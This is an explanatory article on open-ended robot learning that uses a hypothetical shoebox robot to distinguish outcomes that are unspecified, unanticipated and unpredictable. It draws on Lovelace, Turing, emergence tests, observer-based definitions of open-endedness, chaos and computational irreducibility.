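# Open-ended robot learning and outcomes its programmers cannot predict

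## What the programmers fix and what they leave open

Open-ended robot learning is a branch of robotics in which engineers build a robot that keeps acquiring skills without a list of tasks to master. The engineers supply a body, a way of learning and a place to learn in, and the robot develops skills through its own activity. The field took shape around 2000, with some researchers wanting to model how infants develop and others wanting robots that could cope outside the laboratory. *Open-ended learning in robotics*, a project page of ISIR, the robotics institute at Sorbonne University, explains that the designer of an ordinary robot has to anticipate every condition the robot may meet and the right behaviour for each, and that a condition the designer missed can cause the same malfunction every time it recurs.

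Because nobody specifies the skills in advance, such a robot can end up doing something nobody had in mind. The programmers still decide a lot before they switch it on, and those decisions determine how much room it has to do so.

### An imaginary robot in a pen

Picture a two-wheeled robot the size of a shoebox. Before its first run the programmer decides on:

- its body: two driven wheels and a small gripper at the front;
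- its sensors: a coarse camera, a bumper and a microphone;
- its motor commands: a speed for each wheel, and open or close for the gripper;
- its learning rule: before each movement the program predicts the next sensor readings, and afterwards it corrects its predictor by the size of the error;
- its internal reward: learning progress, meaning the recent fall in those prediction errors;
- its surroundings: a walled pen with a ball, a wooden block and a bell that hangs at gripper height;
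- its stopping time: three hours.

This program does not specify ringing the bell as a goal or an action. Even so, the robot may spend almost all of its second hour ringing it, because for a while each tug improves its predictions of the sound. Ringing is then an unspecified outcome, but it can still be an anticipated one, since a programmer who fits a microphone and hangs a bell within reach has probably guessed that the robot may ring it.

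The programmer leaves the rest to be determined during the run: which object the robot reaches first, how long it stays there, the order in which it learns skills, and whether it ever combines two of them, such as by driving the ball into the bell. But the fixed items limit all of these outcomes. Every possible behaviour lies within the robot's sensorimotor space, the set of all combinations of its sensor readings and motor commands, which the programmer determined by choosing the parts. Without the microphone, for example, the robot could not learn about sound.

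The internal reward matters as much as the hardware. Roboticists use the term intrinsic motivation for a reward that the robot computes itself and that does not depend on success at a set task. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) sorts such rewards into three classes, which reward observations unlike those in memory, prediction error, and growing competence at a goal. If the programmer rewarded the shoebox robot for prediction error, it could spend all three hours watching a flickering lamp above the pen, since the flicker never becomes predictable. If the programmer rewarded learning progress instead, the robot would get no reward for watching the lamp, because its prediction errors would not fall.

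### Training for a set task

Suppose the programmer wants the ball in the north corner. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The problem is usually formalised as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action) and a reward function. The programmer chooses the states and actions the program works with, and writes a reward function that gives 1 when the ball is in the north corner and 0 otherwise.

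Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2020) stress in *DREAM Architecture* how much the result depends on these choices. If the designer chooses the state and action spaces badly, the robot will not learn an efficient policy (a rule that maps states to actions), and the designer is at fault. The paper's example of a success is the robot vacuum cleaner, which has sold in the millions. Engineers spent years tuning it for a single well-defined task, yet a significant number of buyers stop using it because its behaviour does not suit their home.

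Training for a set task leaves something open too. The robot may push the ball, drag it or bounce it off a wall, and the programmer may not have thought of the bounce. What the programmer can do is state before the run what will count as success. The open-ended case has no such yardstick built in, so Baldassarre and colleagues propose to add one afterwards. In a first phase the robot explores with no assigned task. In a second, the experimenters draw tasks at random from all those a user might ask for in the same surroundings, and score the robot on them. The best controller settings θ* are then those with the highest average score:

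θ* = arg max over θ of E_g [ E_π [ R(g) ] ]

Here g is a task drawn at random, π is the robot's policy under the settings θ, and R(g) is the reward it collects on that task. The formula measures what the robot learned in the first phase without specifying what it had to learn. Baldassarre and colleagues also concede that most open-ended robots have trained in simplified laboratories that offer little to learn, where their skills are likely to match later requests anyway. These settings also limit surprise, since a programmer can guess a fair part of what will happen with three objects in a pen.

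### Two definitions from the DREAM project

DREAM was a European research project that Sorbonne University coordinated from 2015 to 2018. Its architecture paper contains two definitions of open-ended learning. Under the first, a system can learn a task when its designer knew neither the task nor the domain (the setting in which the robot has to perform it), and it carries experience from one learning session into the next. The second borrows from biology, where open-ended evolution means nature's continuing production of new and adapted forms of life. Doncieux and colleagues apply this idea to a single individual, defining open-ended learning as the "ability to continuously generate creative behaviors", where a creative behaviour is both novel and adapted, meaning that it fulfils some goal.

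A robot can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. A robot that waits idle until its owner sets it a job no engineer had imagined, and then learns the job, could meet the first without inventing anything on its own. The shoebox robot produces behaviours unprompted, but its programmer built the pen and knows the domain. Programmers also know the domain in most laboratory experiments, so on a strict reading of the first definition these experiments only approximate open-ended learning. The second definition fits them better, if one counts goals that the robot sets itself and accepts three hours as "continuously". Current usage also leans towards the second definition. *From Language to Drives* (2026), a paper on aligning autonomous robots with human purposes, describes systems that continuously generate new goals and extend their behaviour beyond predefined tasks.

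Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found only one earlier paper that explicitly defines open-ended learning, a 2018 forerunner of the DREAM architecture paper. They object that each task in its framework comes with a reward function from outside, but no designer can supply rewards in advance for tasks nobody can anticipate. Their own definition depends on whether an observer keeps finding the output new.

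People often confuse open-ended learning with lifelong learning. A lifelong learner meets many tasks in sequence, reuses old knowledge on new ones and avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills as it learns later ones. In the original formulation, as Doncieux and colleagues recount it, all the tasks share state and action spaces that the designer knows beforehand; open-ended learning drops that assumption. A shoebox robot that worked through ball, block and bell in the order of a written list, and kept all three skills, would be a lifelong learner but not an open-ended one. *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026) similarly criticises much current work for using a largely predefined learning procedure, even though the sequence of tasks may be long.

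An arm that moves at random hardly ever touches an object, so a robot that starts with no ready-made representations gathers almost no useful experience. The DREAM researchers therefore gave their robots some to begin with, hoping the robots could later do without them.

### Runs, replicates and seeds

A run is one execution of an experiment from its starting state to its end. Replicates are several runs made under the same conditions so that researchers can compare the outcomes. Learning programs routinely make random choices, for instance to pick the first movements. They make these choices using a formula that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In simulation, replicates commonly differ only in their seed.

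A programmer can replay a simulated run exactly. *Simulation*, a page in the manual for MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many robotics researchers use, describes its simulations as deterministic: if the complete state of one simulation is copied into another and both are advanced, the results are identical. If a simulated shoebox robot first rings its bell at minute 71 under seed 42, it will do so again when the programmer repeats the run. But exact replay does not make a run predictable, because the programmer may have had no way to learn when the bell would ring except by running the program.

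Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, from the documentation of another robot simulator, limits the guarantee to the same hardware and software version, and to rigid and jointed bodies, which excludes cloth and soft objects. Results can vary because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digit, and graphics processors do not always use the same order. MuJoCo's manual warns that many physical systems magnify such small differences exponentially. The learning software can add variation of its own. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, the manual of the reinforcement learning library verl, says that by default two runs with identical settings can produce different reward curves. Careful researchers now record the machine as well as the seed. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026), one measure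 shifted by 2 to 4 percent between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor.

Nobody can exactly restore the starting state of an experiment with a physical robot. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses seeds to generate arrangements of IKEA shelves, doors and drawers that any laboratory can rebuild. Even with the same arrangement, a robot succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of learned control programs on low-cost robot arms, lists more mundane causes of variation: the room light varied, operators twice reset a scene wrongly, and an eye-drops carton wore out.

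Such variation need not be pure chance. In one data set, a robot arm pushed a block along the same 150-millimetre line, relative to the block, 2000 times on each of four surfaces, and the block's paths spread out, sometimes into separate groups. Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, traced most of the spread to ordinary mechanics. The robot dragged the block back only roughly into place after each push, so the next push began at a different angle, and the surfaces resisted sliding more in some directions than in others. The block's rotation, which would have looked random to an experimenter who ignored the starting angle, followed from that angle almost deterministically, apart from some noise and the wear of two of the plastics.

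Repetition helps only if the right thing is repeated. Gläßer and colleagues work this out for a robot's average success over K arrangements with J attempts at each task:

variance of the average = (σ² + B/J) / K

σ² measures how much success differs between arrangements, and B how much it varies between attempts at the same tasks. More attempts shrink B/J and leave σ² untouched, so only more arrangements can bring the variance below σ²/K. The same logic carries over to learning if independent training runs take the place of arrangements. A thousand tests of one trained robot measure that robot very well, and reveal next to nothing about what a second training run would have produced. *ThinkWorld* (2026), a robot-learning paper whose training results come from a single seed, includes exactly this caution about its own confidence intervals.

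### Experiments without a prediction

In a controlled experiment, the researcher states a hypothesis, expects a fairly precise result, and tests for it by varying some factors while holding others steady. In *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, Amigoni and Schiaffonati looked for this pattern in 11 papers that won cognitive robotics awards at two large conferences between 2010 and 2015, and had difficulty finding any experiment that fitted it completely. They propose the term "explorative experiment" for much of what roboticists do instead, which is to investigate what a robot system can do, alone and in its environment, without a proper theory for predicting the results.

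Amigoni and Schiaffonati's definition of an explorative experiment has four parts. The experiment tests an artefact that people built for some purpose. It aims to improve the artefact round by round and find its limits, rather than to test a general theory. The robot's designers often run the experiment themselves. The experimenters cannot control every factor from the start, and they gain some control only after the robot is in its environment. Amigoni and Schiaffonati attribute the unpredictability to the complexity of the robot's interacting modules and to its interactions with a physical and social world that nobody can model well.

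The shoebox robot could serve in either kind of study. A programmer who writes down "robots with the learning-progress reward will touch the bell more often than robots that move at random" and then makes twenty replicates of each has a controlled experiment, while one who switches the robot on to see what it does has an explorative one. Exploring is a sensible way to begin, but without a written expectation, nobody can later check a claim that the result was a surprise, and the person making the claim usually built the robot. Amigoni and Schiaffonati worry that the limited repeatability of such experiments could lead to over-optimistic interpretations. Their sample is small and covers autonomous robotics in general, so it cannot show how common the problem is in open-ended learning.

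### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from four lines of research, in which programmers fix different things. In developmental robotics, which is modeled on infant learning, they fix a learning mechanism and often an intrinsic motivation, and a single robot develops skills from its own experience. In language games, they fix the script of an exchange but leave the words open. One agent names something, another interprets the name, and both adjust their vocabulary. In evolutionary robotics, researchers write a scoring rule, and a computer copies and mutates the highest-scoring controllers over many generations. In large-scale reinforcement learning, agents practice extensively in simulation, and in some projects, such as one at DeepMind, the training process changes the tasks as the agents improve.

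One can ask whether the designers failed to expect a result from these experiments, whether replicates reproduce it, and whether anyone could have worked it out without running the experiment or an equivalent simulation. The answers depend on whether the result describes the kind of behaviour the robot reaches, the course of a single run, or the statistics over many runs. The shoebox robot's programmer might confidently expect it to make some kind of noise with objects, have no idea that the bell will first ring at minute 71, and need twenty replicates to find out how often the bell comes before the ball.

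## What it means for an outcome to be unanticipated

A roboticist who reports that a robot did something "nobody programmed" may mean any of three things. An outcome is unspecified if the program does not explicitly include it as a goal or an action. It is unanticipated if the designers did not expect it. It is unpredictable if nobody could have worked it out without running the experiment or an equivalent simulation.

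Anyone who can read the code can check whether it specifies an outcome. Checking whether the designers anticipated the outcome requires a record, written before the run, of what they expected. Showing that the outcome was unpredictable is much harder, because it means ruling out every method anyone could have used to predict it, including methods nobody tried.

The shoebox robot's bell-ringing was unspecified but easy to anticipate, and so was the wall-following of a robot that Luc Steels described in 1994. Its program combined two simple behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles. The robot did not sense whether it was keeping an even distance from the wall, and neither behaviour used that distance. But a robot that steers towards walls and away from obstacles will end up travelling alongside a wall. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère point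 out that an observer who knows the two behaviours can readily deduce this.

An outcome can also be predictable but unanticipated. The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) wrote that machines often surprised him because he would assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, then forget that he had assumed it. He could have predicted the result by calculating more carefully. The programmer of the shoebox robot could make the same sort of mistake by hanging the bell two centimetres too low, so that it rang whenever the robot drove underneath. Measuring the bell's height would have been enough to predict this.

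A programmer may also specify an outcome without anticipating it, for example by rewarding the robot for putting the ball in the north corner while privately expecting it to fail. Or the programmer may bet that the bell will first ring at minute 71 and be right by luck, even if nobody could have calculated the minute.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Some people have held that a programmed machine cannot surprise its programmers. They usually trace the idea to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In Note G, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

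Lovelace accepted that the engine could produce unanticipated results, and denied only that it would originate them. In Note F, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she stressed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, so long as people knew the series of operations to go through. She also imagined inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily and letting the engine deduce results that people "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little from this beyond philosophical amusement.

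The version that matters for robots is the later claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", which Turing considered a better variant.

1. A machine carries out only the orders that people have given it.
2. People who give orders know everything that follows from them.
3. So nothing a machine does can surprise the people who gave the orders.

Turing first drew on his own experience to reject the claim that machines can never surprise us. They often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated too little or too hastily, as when he assumed that two voltages were the same. He admitted that people might criticize these bad habits, but said the habits cast no doubt on his reports of being surprised.

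He then identified step 2 as the false premise. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all of its consequences. Because the assumption is often useful, people easily forget that it is false. They then conclude that merely working out consequences has no value, although in practice this is how they learn what their orders entail.

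Turing expected his critic to answer that the surprise came from Turing's own creative mental act and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the surprise comes from a person or a book. The critic's point, if it worked, would therefore also apply to surprising people.

Turing's reply refutes the claim that machines never surprise anyone, but it shows only that their outcomes can be unanticipated. He said he would have been less surprised if he had calculated more, so his surprises are not evidence that anything was unpredictable. They also don't settle whether the machine originated anything, which Lovelace had denied.

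Turing wrote that a programmer who uses a computer for ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear mental picture of its state at every moment, whereas the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also asked how a learning machine can change its rules if those rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, and only lesser, temporarily valid rules change. In the shoebox robot, the instruction to correct the predictor after each error stays the same for all three hours, while the contents of the predictor change with every movement.

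Boschetti and Gray, in *A Turing test for emergence*, defend a modern view similar to Lovelace's. They argue that a program's code and starting data determine its output as Euclid's axioms determine Pythagoras' theorem, so a simulation transforms information without creating any. They grant that the output helps limited human minds see consequences they sometimes could not have envisaged, which is essentially Turing's point. Both sides therefore agree that a program can surprise people, but they disagree about whether it creates anything new when it does.

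Boschetti and Gray make an exception for computers that interact with the outside world while they run, and a physical robot is one. Its next sensor reading depends on how a real ball rolls across the floor, neither of which is part of the program. In a simulator, the ball and floor are part of the program, so the comparison with a theorem fully applies.

### The emergence test

Ronald and his co-authors were worried about the opposite mistake, calling a surprising result emergent without looking for its cause. They observe that when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer expects to work overtime debugging it. When the same thing happens in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in computers and robots, researchers may announce "emergent behavior" and move on. To limit when the word can be used, Ronald and his colleagues proposed a three-clause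 test involving a designer and an observer, who may be the same person.

The design clause requires the designer to have built the system by describing local interactions between its components. The language of that description is called L1. One example is Langton's ant, a simulated creature that moves forward one cell at a time on a grid of black and white cells. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. If it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. L1 for the ant consists of terms for single moves, colours and turns.

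The observation clause requires the observer to know the design completely but to describe what the running system does in another language, L2. For the ant, L2 is about patterns that spread across thousands of cells over tens of thousands of moves. Described in L2, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction.

The surprise clause requires that L1 and L2 are distinct and that the observer is surprised because the causal link between them is not obvious. Ronald and colleagues know the ant's rules, but the highway still surprises them, so the ant passes. They also judge that a colony of simulated wasps passes. The wasps build realistic nests, although each one decides what to do only by looking up the local arrangement of bricks in a table.

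Ronald and colleagues reject Steels's claim that his robot's wall following is emergent, because the step from its two component behaviours to wall following is too easy to surprise anyone. Steels had called it emergent because describing it takes a category, equal distance from the wall, that is not needed to describe the components. This does satisfy the requirement of two languages.

The test's surprise clause concerns whether the observer can see how a behaviour comes about, and people often expect things they cannot explain. Passing the test therefore does not quite show that an outcome was unspecified or unanticipated. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, apply the test to evolved robots and conclude that they pass. They also note that researchers usually write the scoring rule in L2 terms. Suppose a researcher scores controllers for avoiding obstacles and, many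 generations later, gets a robot that avoids obstacles. The researcher specified this outcome as a goal and hoped for it, but it still counts as emergent under the test if nobody can see how the evolved connections between sensors and motors produce it.

### Mail carts, garbage robots and grades of surprise

Ronald and Sipper distinguish three grades of surprise and illustrate two of them with invented engineering jobs. In the first, an engineer has to automate the mail rounds in a large office building using carts that follow fluorescent lines on the floor. The client specifies in L2 terms that the carts should visit certain areas, avoid getting stuck and leave people room to walk. The engineer turns this into an L1 design, a layout of lines. The engineer can predict how a given layout will work out from geometry and experience with similar carts, so the carts should do exactly what everyone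 expects. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprise".

The company's president is impressed and asks for what he thinks is a similar robot, one that clears scraps of paper and empty cans from the research department at night. This time the engineer evolves the controller. In tests the robot picks up 72 percent of the items, and the president is ready to pay for it. The engineer is fascinated by the robot's strange trajectories but cannot fully explain them in terms of sensors, motors and control algorithms. If the rooms or the disposal policy changed, the engineer would have to evolve the robot again. Ronald and Sipper compare this "unsurprising surprise" to planning your own surprise birthday party.

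"Surprising surprise" means being completely taken aback. Ronald and Sipper's earlier paper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, gives the example of a flocking experiment that suddenly produces totally bewildering behaviour, perhaps not flocking at all. They remark that in engineering this degree of surprise is almost always nasty. In another of their stories, a neural network recognises 98.5 percent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 percent on its first day at city hall. The designer eventually works out that the lighting was different, but cannot explain the failure in terms of neurons and connection weights.

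The grades roughly match how much of the outcome the designer anticipated. The mail cart's engineer foresees both the kind of behaviour and the route. The garbage robot's engineer foresees the kind of behaviour, since the robot was evolved to collect garbage, but not the path it takes across the room. In the flocking experiment, the designer does not foresee even the kind of behaviour.

Open-ended learning makes these grades harder to apply, because the programmer has no set task to compare the result with. The grade depends instead on how specific the programmer's expectation was. A programmer who expects the shoebox robot "to do something with the objects" will find nearly every outcome unsurprising, but one who expects it to push the ball for three hours will be surprised by the bell.

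### Whether surprise wears off

An obvious objection to putting surprise in a test of emergence is that surprise depends on the observer and fades even when the system stays the same. Ronald and colleagues give an example themselves. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published simulated birds that followed three rules: keep clear of their neighbours, match their neighbours' average heading, and move towards their neighbours' average position. The flock parted smoothly around obstacles and rejoined on the other side. Ronald and colleagues write that this was a clear case of emergence at the time, but one could argue that it no longer passes the test, because the technique became so common in computer graphics that it stopped surprising people.

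They reply that the criterion was always how hard the observer has to work to close the gap between L1 and L2, not momentary amazement, since people are easy to surprise. A card trick stops being puzzling as soon as someone explains it. The garbage robot keeps surprising its engineer, even when it works as intended, because the engineer has no full explanation of what it does.

This reply handles the magician well, but it fits poorly with their verdict on the birds. An animator can use flocking software for years without understanding why three rules make a flock part around a pillar. The animator is no longer surprised because the behavior is familiar, but the gap is as wide as before. If what matters is how hard the gap is to close, the birds should lose the label only when someone finds an easy explanation.

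Difficulty also depends on who is trying. Ronald and Sipper expect that after some years of experience, engineers will understand an emergent process better and it will become a predictable routine. Difficulty is a better criterion than amazement because it lasts longer and a whole research community can share it, but it still describes a relation between the robot and the people studying it. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997) accept this openly in *Detection and emergence*, which combines two earlier definitions of emergence into one based on detection and complexity and makes the observer's role an explicit part of it.

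A claim that an outcome was unanticipated avoids the problem because it concerns what the designers expected at a particular time. If they did not expect the bell on the morning of the run, that remains true however well they understand it by the evening. Ronald and colleagues come close to requiring a written record of these expectations. They note that anyone who defines emergence as a departure from the observer's model would want to write down her expectations beforehand, and they suggest that the design clause could become "Design (Expectations)".

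### Definitions of open-endedness that include an observer

Two recent definitions of open-endedness also depend on an observer, but they require a sequence of surprises rather than a single one. Sigaud and colleagues consider a process that generates "tokens", such as goals, behaviours or the bodies of evolved creatures. An observer considers the process open-ended if, after any given time, it will still generate a token that is new to that observer. The observer may be a person or an algorithm with some measure of novelty. The number of distinct tokens therefore has no upper limit.

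No experiment can directly confirm that a robot is an open-ended learner, because it would have to run forever. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the number of new goals the robot discovers against time and extrapolating. The robot is an open-ended learner if the curve keeps climbing, even as slowly as a logarithm, rather than leveling off at a constant.

The definition is also very permissive. An undemanding observer would be satisfied by a robot whose goals are to count to 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, or by one that aims for ever higher speeds that gradually approach its maximum. Sigaud and colleagues describe both cases as simplistic and suggest stricter observers, who would only accept tokens that are "substantially" or "interestingly" new. The counting robot also shows that an outcome can be both new and anticipated, since everybody knows what each new number will be.

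Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, define novelty through prediction instead. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs, research papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer has a statistical model that learns from the artefacts so far and predicts later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error the observer makes about artefact T after seeing the sequence up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if

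for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artefact; there will always be a later one that the observer would predict even less well. The system is learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. Learnable means that the observer predicts any given artefact better after seeing more of what came before it. To estimate the observer's average prediction error, Hughes and colleagues suggest watching identical copies of the system, which in a robot experiment would be replicates.

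A table of invented numbers illustrates the two conditions. In this example, an observer watches a robot for some hours and then tries to predict what it will do in later hours.

| Hours watched | Error about hour 3 | Error about hour 4 | Error about hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 to 3 | – | 4 | 6 |

The errors increase along each row, which is novelty, and decrease down each column, which is learnability. The counting robot doesn't show this pattern, because every error is zero once the observer has grasped the rule.

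Random noise is not open-ended either. Hughes and colleagues consider a television that shows uniform static. The observer can learn the statistics of the static but cannot predict the individual dots, which are as hard to predict in the thousandth frame as in the tenth. Every row of the table would therefore be flat, say 5, 5, 5, and without a rise there is no novelty. If somebody keeps switching the television to new channels with arbitrary statistics, the observer may experience novelty at each switch. But watching the old channels does not help the observer predict the next one, so the errors do not fall down the columns and the system is not learnable. A system can therefore be impossible to predict in detail without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues quote the researcher Lisa Soros, who says that observers of an open-ended system will be surprised "in a way that makes sense in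 retrospect".

Whether outcomes are novel or learnable can depend on the observer. A mouse might find a series of new aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might not find them novel. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would never find AlphaZero's play novel, while an average human player would find it novel early on but eventually stop being able to learn from it.

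Whether an outcome is unanticipated by the robot's designer depends on how much the designer can compute. A designer with the code, the seed and unlimited computing power could run a simulated robot in advance and predict its whole run without error, so no deterministic simulation would be open-ended for that designer. Real designers fall far short of this, but they still know more than outsiders do. Turing once wrote a small program that, given any sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number, but he had the program and could work through it. A designer's advantage is probably largest early in a run, when the fixed rules explain most of what the robot does, and smaller once the robot's behaviour depends on things it has learned that nobody has inspected.

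Designers are also awkward observers because Hughes and colleagues require that the observer cannot intervene in the system and that the measure of error is fixed in advance, without any knowledge of the system. A designer who watches the run and then picks a measure on which the result looks new breaks the second requirement. Letting someone else choose the measure would be safer.

Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a huge range of simulated tasks. Novelty began to plateau after about a month of training, so they class AdA as open-ended over that horizon. A limited horizon is a more usable standard for robots than an infinite one, because battery life and funding limit how long robots can run.

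### A robot that calls to another robot

Suppose a robot, the learner, can move its head and limbs and make sounds, and its internal reward is learning progress. The designers place a second robot, the responder, in front of it and program the responder to answer whenever the learner vocalises towards it. Partway through the run, the learner begins to vocalise to the responder much more often. Developmental roboticists have run an experiment of roughly this kind, and an observer could easily describe the result as two robots starting to talk.

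The designers specified some parts of this outcome but not others. Making a sound is one of the learner's motor commands, and the designers wrote the responder's answers, which are half of the "conversation". But no line of code tells the learner to prefer the responder to anything else within reach, or rewards it for getting an answer.

The designers can hardly claim that the preference was unanticipated, because people do not program a robot to answer calls without considering that another robot might call it. At most they may have been unsure, since expectation ranges from thinking something possible to counting on it. They could still have been wrong about details, such as whether the learner would start vocalising before or after it took an interest in other objects, or whether it would do so in nearly every replicate or only half. A designer who had predicted in writing that it would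 happen in about 70 percent of runs could be surprised by 20 percent. Without such a record, the fairest guess is that the outcome was what Ronald and Sipper would call unsurprising surprise.

One can predict the kind of behaviour before the run, with a short argument and no computer. The responder answers reliably, so the learner should get better at predicting its answers with practice. The learner's reward measures this improvement, so the learner should spend time vocalising to the responder until it has little left to learn. The argument could be wrong, for instance if the learner rarely happens to face the responder. Still, it makes the gap between L1 and L2 fairly easy to close, so the case is closer to the wall-following robot than to Langton's ant.

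We cannot tell from the argument at what minute the vocalising will start, because that depends on which movements the learner happens to try first and how each one affects its predictor. The designers know of no shortcut for finding out, so they may well have to run the experiment, but a shortcut could still exist.

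## What theory says about the limits of prediction

The designers of the calling robot could not predict the minute when it would start vocalising to its neighbour. Four obstacles could have prevented them. Small differences at the start may grow until they change the outcome. Something nobody knew about beforehand may enter the run from outside. There may be no quicker way to get the answer than to go through every step. Or the question may belong to a class that no computer program can answer in general. These obstacles are often grouped together as "unpredictability", but they have different remedies, and some hardly matter for a robot that spends three hours in a pen.

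### Small differences that grow

Take a number x between 0 and 1 and apply this rule again and again:

next x = 4 · x · (1 − x)

The rule contains no chance at all. Here is what it does to two starting values that differ by one ten-thousandth:

| Step | Start at 0.3000 | Start at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

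The two sequences are nearly the same for the first few steps, but by step 14 they are at opposite ends of the range. The gap doubles at each step on average, so someone who knows the starting value to one part in 10,000 can predict only about 13 steps ahead. A measurement a thousand times more accurate would add only ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

Learning can magnify small differences too. Two shoebox robots that set off at almost the same angle may pass on different sides of the block, so one reaches the bell and the other the ball. From then on they train their predictors on different data, so they go to different places next.

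But many robot behaviours shrink differences. If the wall-following robot is nudged two centimetres sideways, it steers back, and a minute later the nudge no longer affects its distance from the wall. Even when a simulated run is sensitive to small differences, a programmer can repeat it by restoring the starting state exactly. Sensitivity also doesn't prevent the prediction of averages. For the rule above, mathematicians can prove that almost every starting value produces a sequence that spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run.

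### What nobody knows about the surroundings

A physical robot also encounters events that its program does not describe, such as sunlight moving across the floor or a visitor picking up the ball. These events can change the course of a run even if the robot damps every small error.

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) uses "external conditions" for everything that, together with a system's rules, determines its later states. A closed system that follows fixed rules has just one external condition, its starting state. For an open system, everything that enters from outside is also an external condition, and if the rules involve chance, so is each chance event. Nobody has the full list of these conditions for a laboratory that people can enter, so Bedau concludes that people can predict open systems only "in principle".

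Designers can reduce this kind of ignorance, unlike a mathematical barrier, for example by blacking out the window and locking the door. They can also log every sensor reading and, if the learning software is deterministic, replay the log to reproduce the motor commands. This explains the run afterwards but does not predict it. Sometimes designers know how often a disturbance happens but not when. If visitors come in on one afternoon in ten, about two of twenty afternoon replicates will include a visitor.

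Ignorance of the surroundings affects a robot vacuum cleaner with a fixed program just as much as a robot that sets its own goals, so it is not specific to learning either.

### When simulation is the only way

Even if a system is closed and its designers know its rules and exact starting state, predicting it may take as much computation as running it. This is usually called computational irreducibility, a term the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced in the 1980s. A process is irreducible if no method can find its state at a distant step with substantially less computation than going through the steps in between.

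Bedau illustrates the idea with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone can therefore work out that a lone glider will have moved 1,000 cells after 4,000 steps, without going through each step.

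The R pentomino also has five living cells, but nobody has found a shortcut of this kind for it. It spreads irregularly and throws off debris and gliders. People didn't know whether it would grow forever until they ran it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Bedau calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the system's small parts and its external conditions, but only by simulation. Unlike Ronald and colleagues' test for emergence, this definition does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. Bedau says that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate the R pentomino, a starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life, although it would finish sooner.

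Weak emergence is hard to establish because it requires that no shortcut exists, and Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof of this even for the R pentomino. He thinks that such claims can still have good empirical support. That support consists of experience with similar systems and everyone's failure so far to find a shortcut, so for a particular robot the claim should stay provisional. The label is also broad. Bedau accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules, and says that weak emergence is the rule rather than the exception. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues for a narrower definition that also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full listing can reproduce them. For example, "It spent the second hour at the bell" summarises thousands of wheel movements,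 whereas a list of the movements might not shorten much.

Even when a process is irreducible, its simulation can be run ahead of time. If a simulator works a hundred times faster than real time, it reaches the shoebox robot's minute 71 in 43 seconds. Bedau grants that anyone who knows the rules and the external conditions can predict a weakly emergent outcome with certainty this way. He mentions another philosopher, M. A. Stone, who would not call this prediction, since it consists of watching the outcome happen. For someone who wants to know whether a robot will break something tomorrow, the simulator's accuracy matters more than what the method is called. A simulator only approximates a physical robot, so small differences and unknown surroundings can again make the outcome hard to predict.

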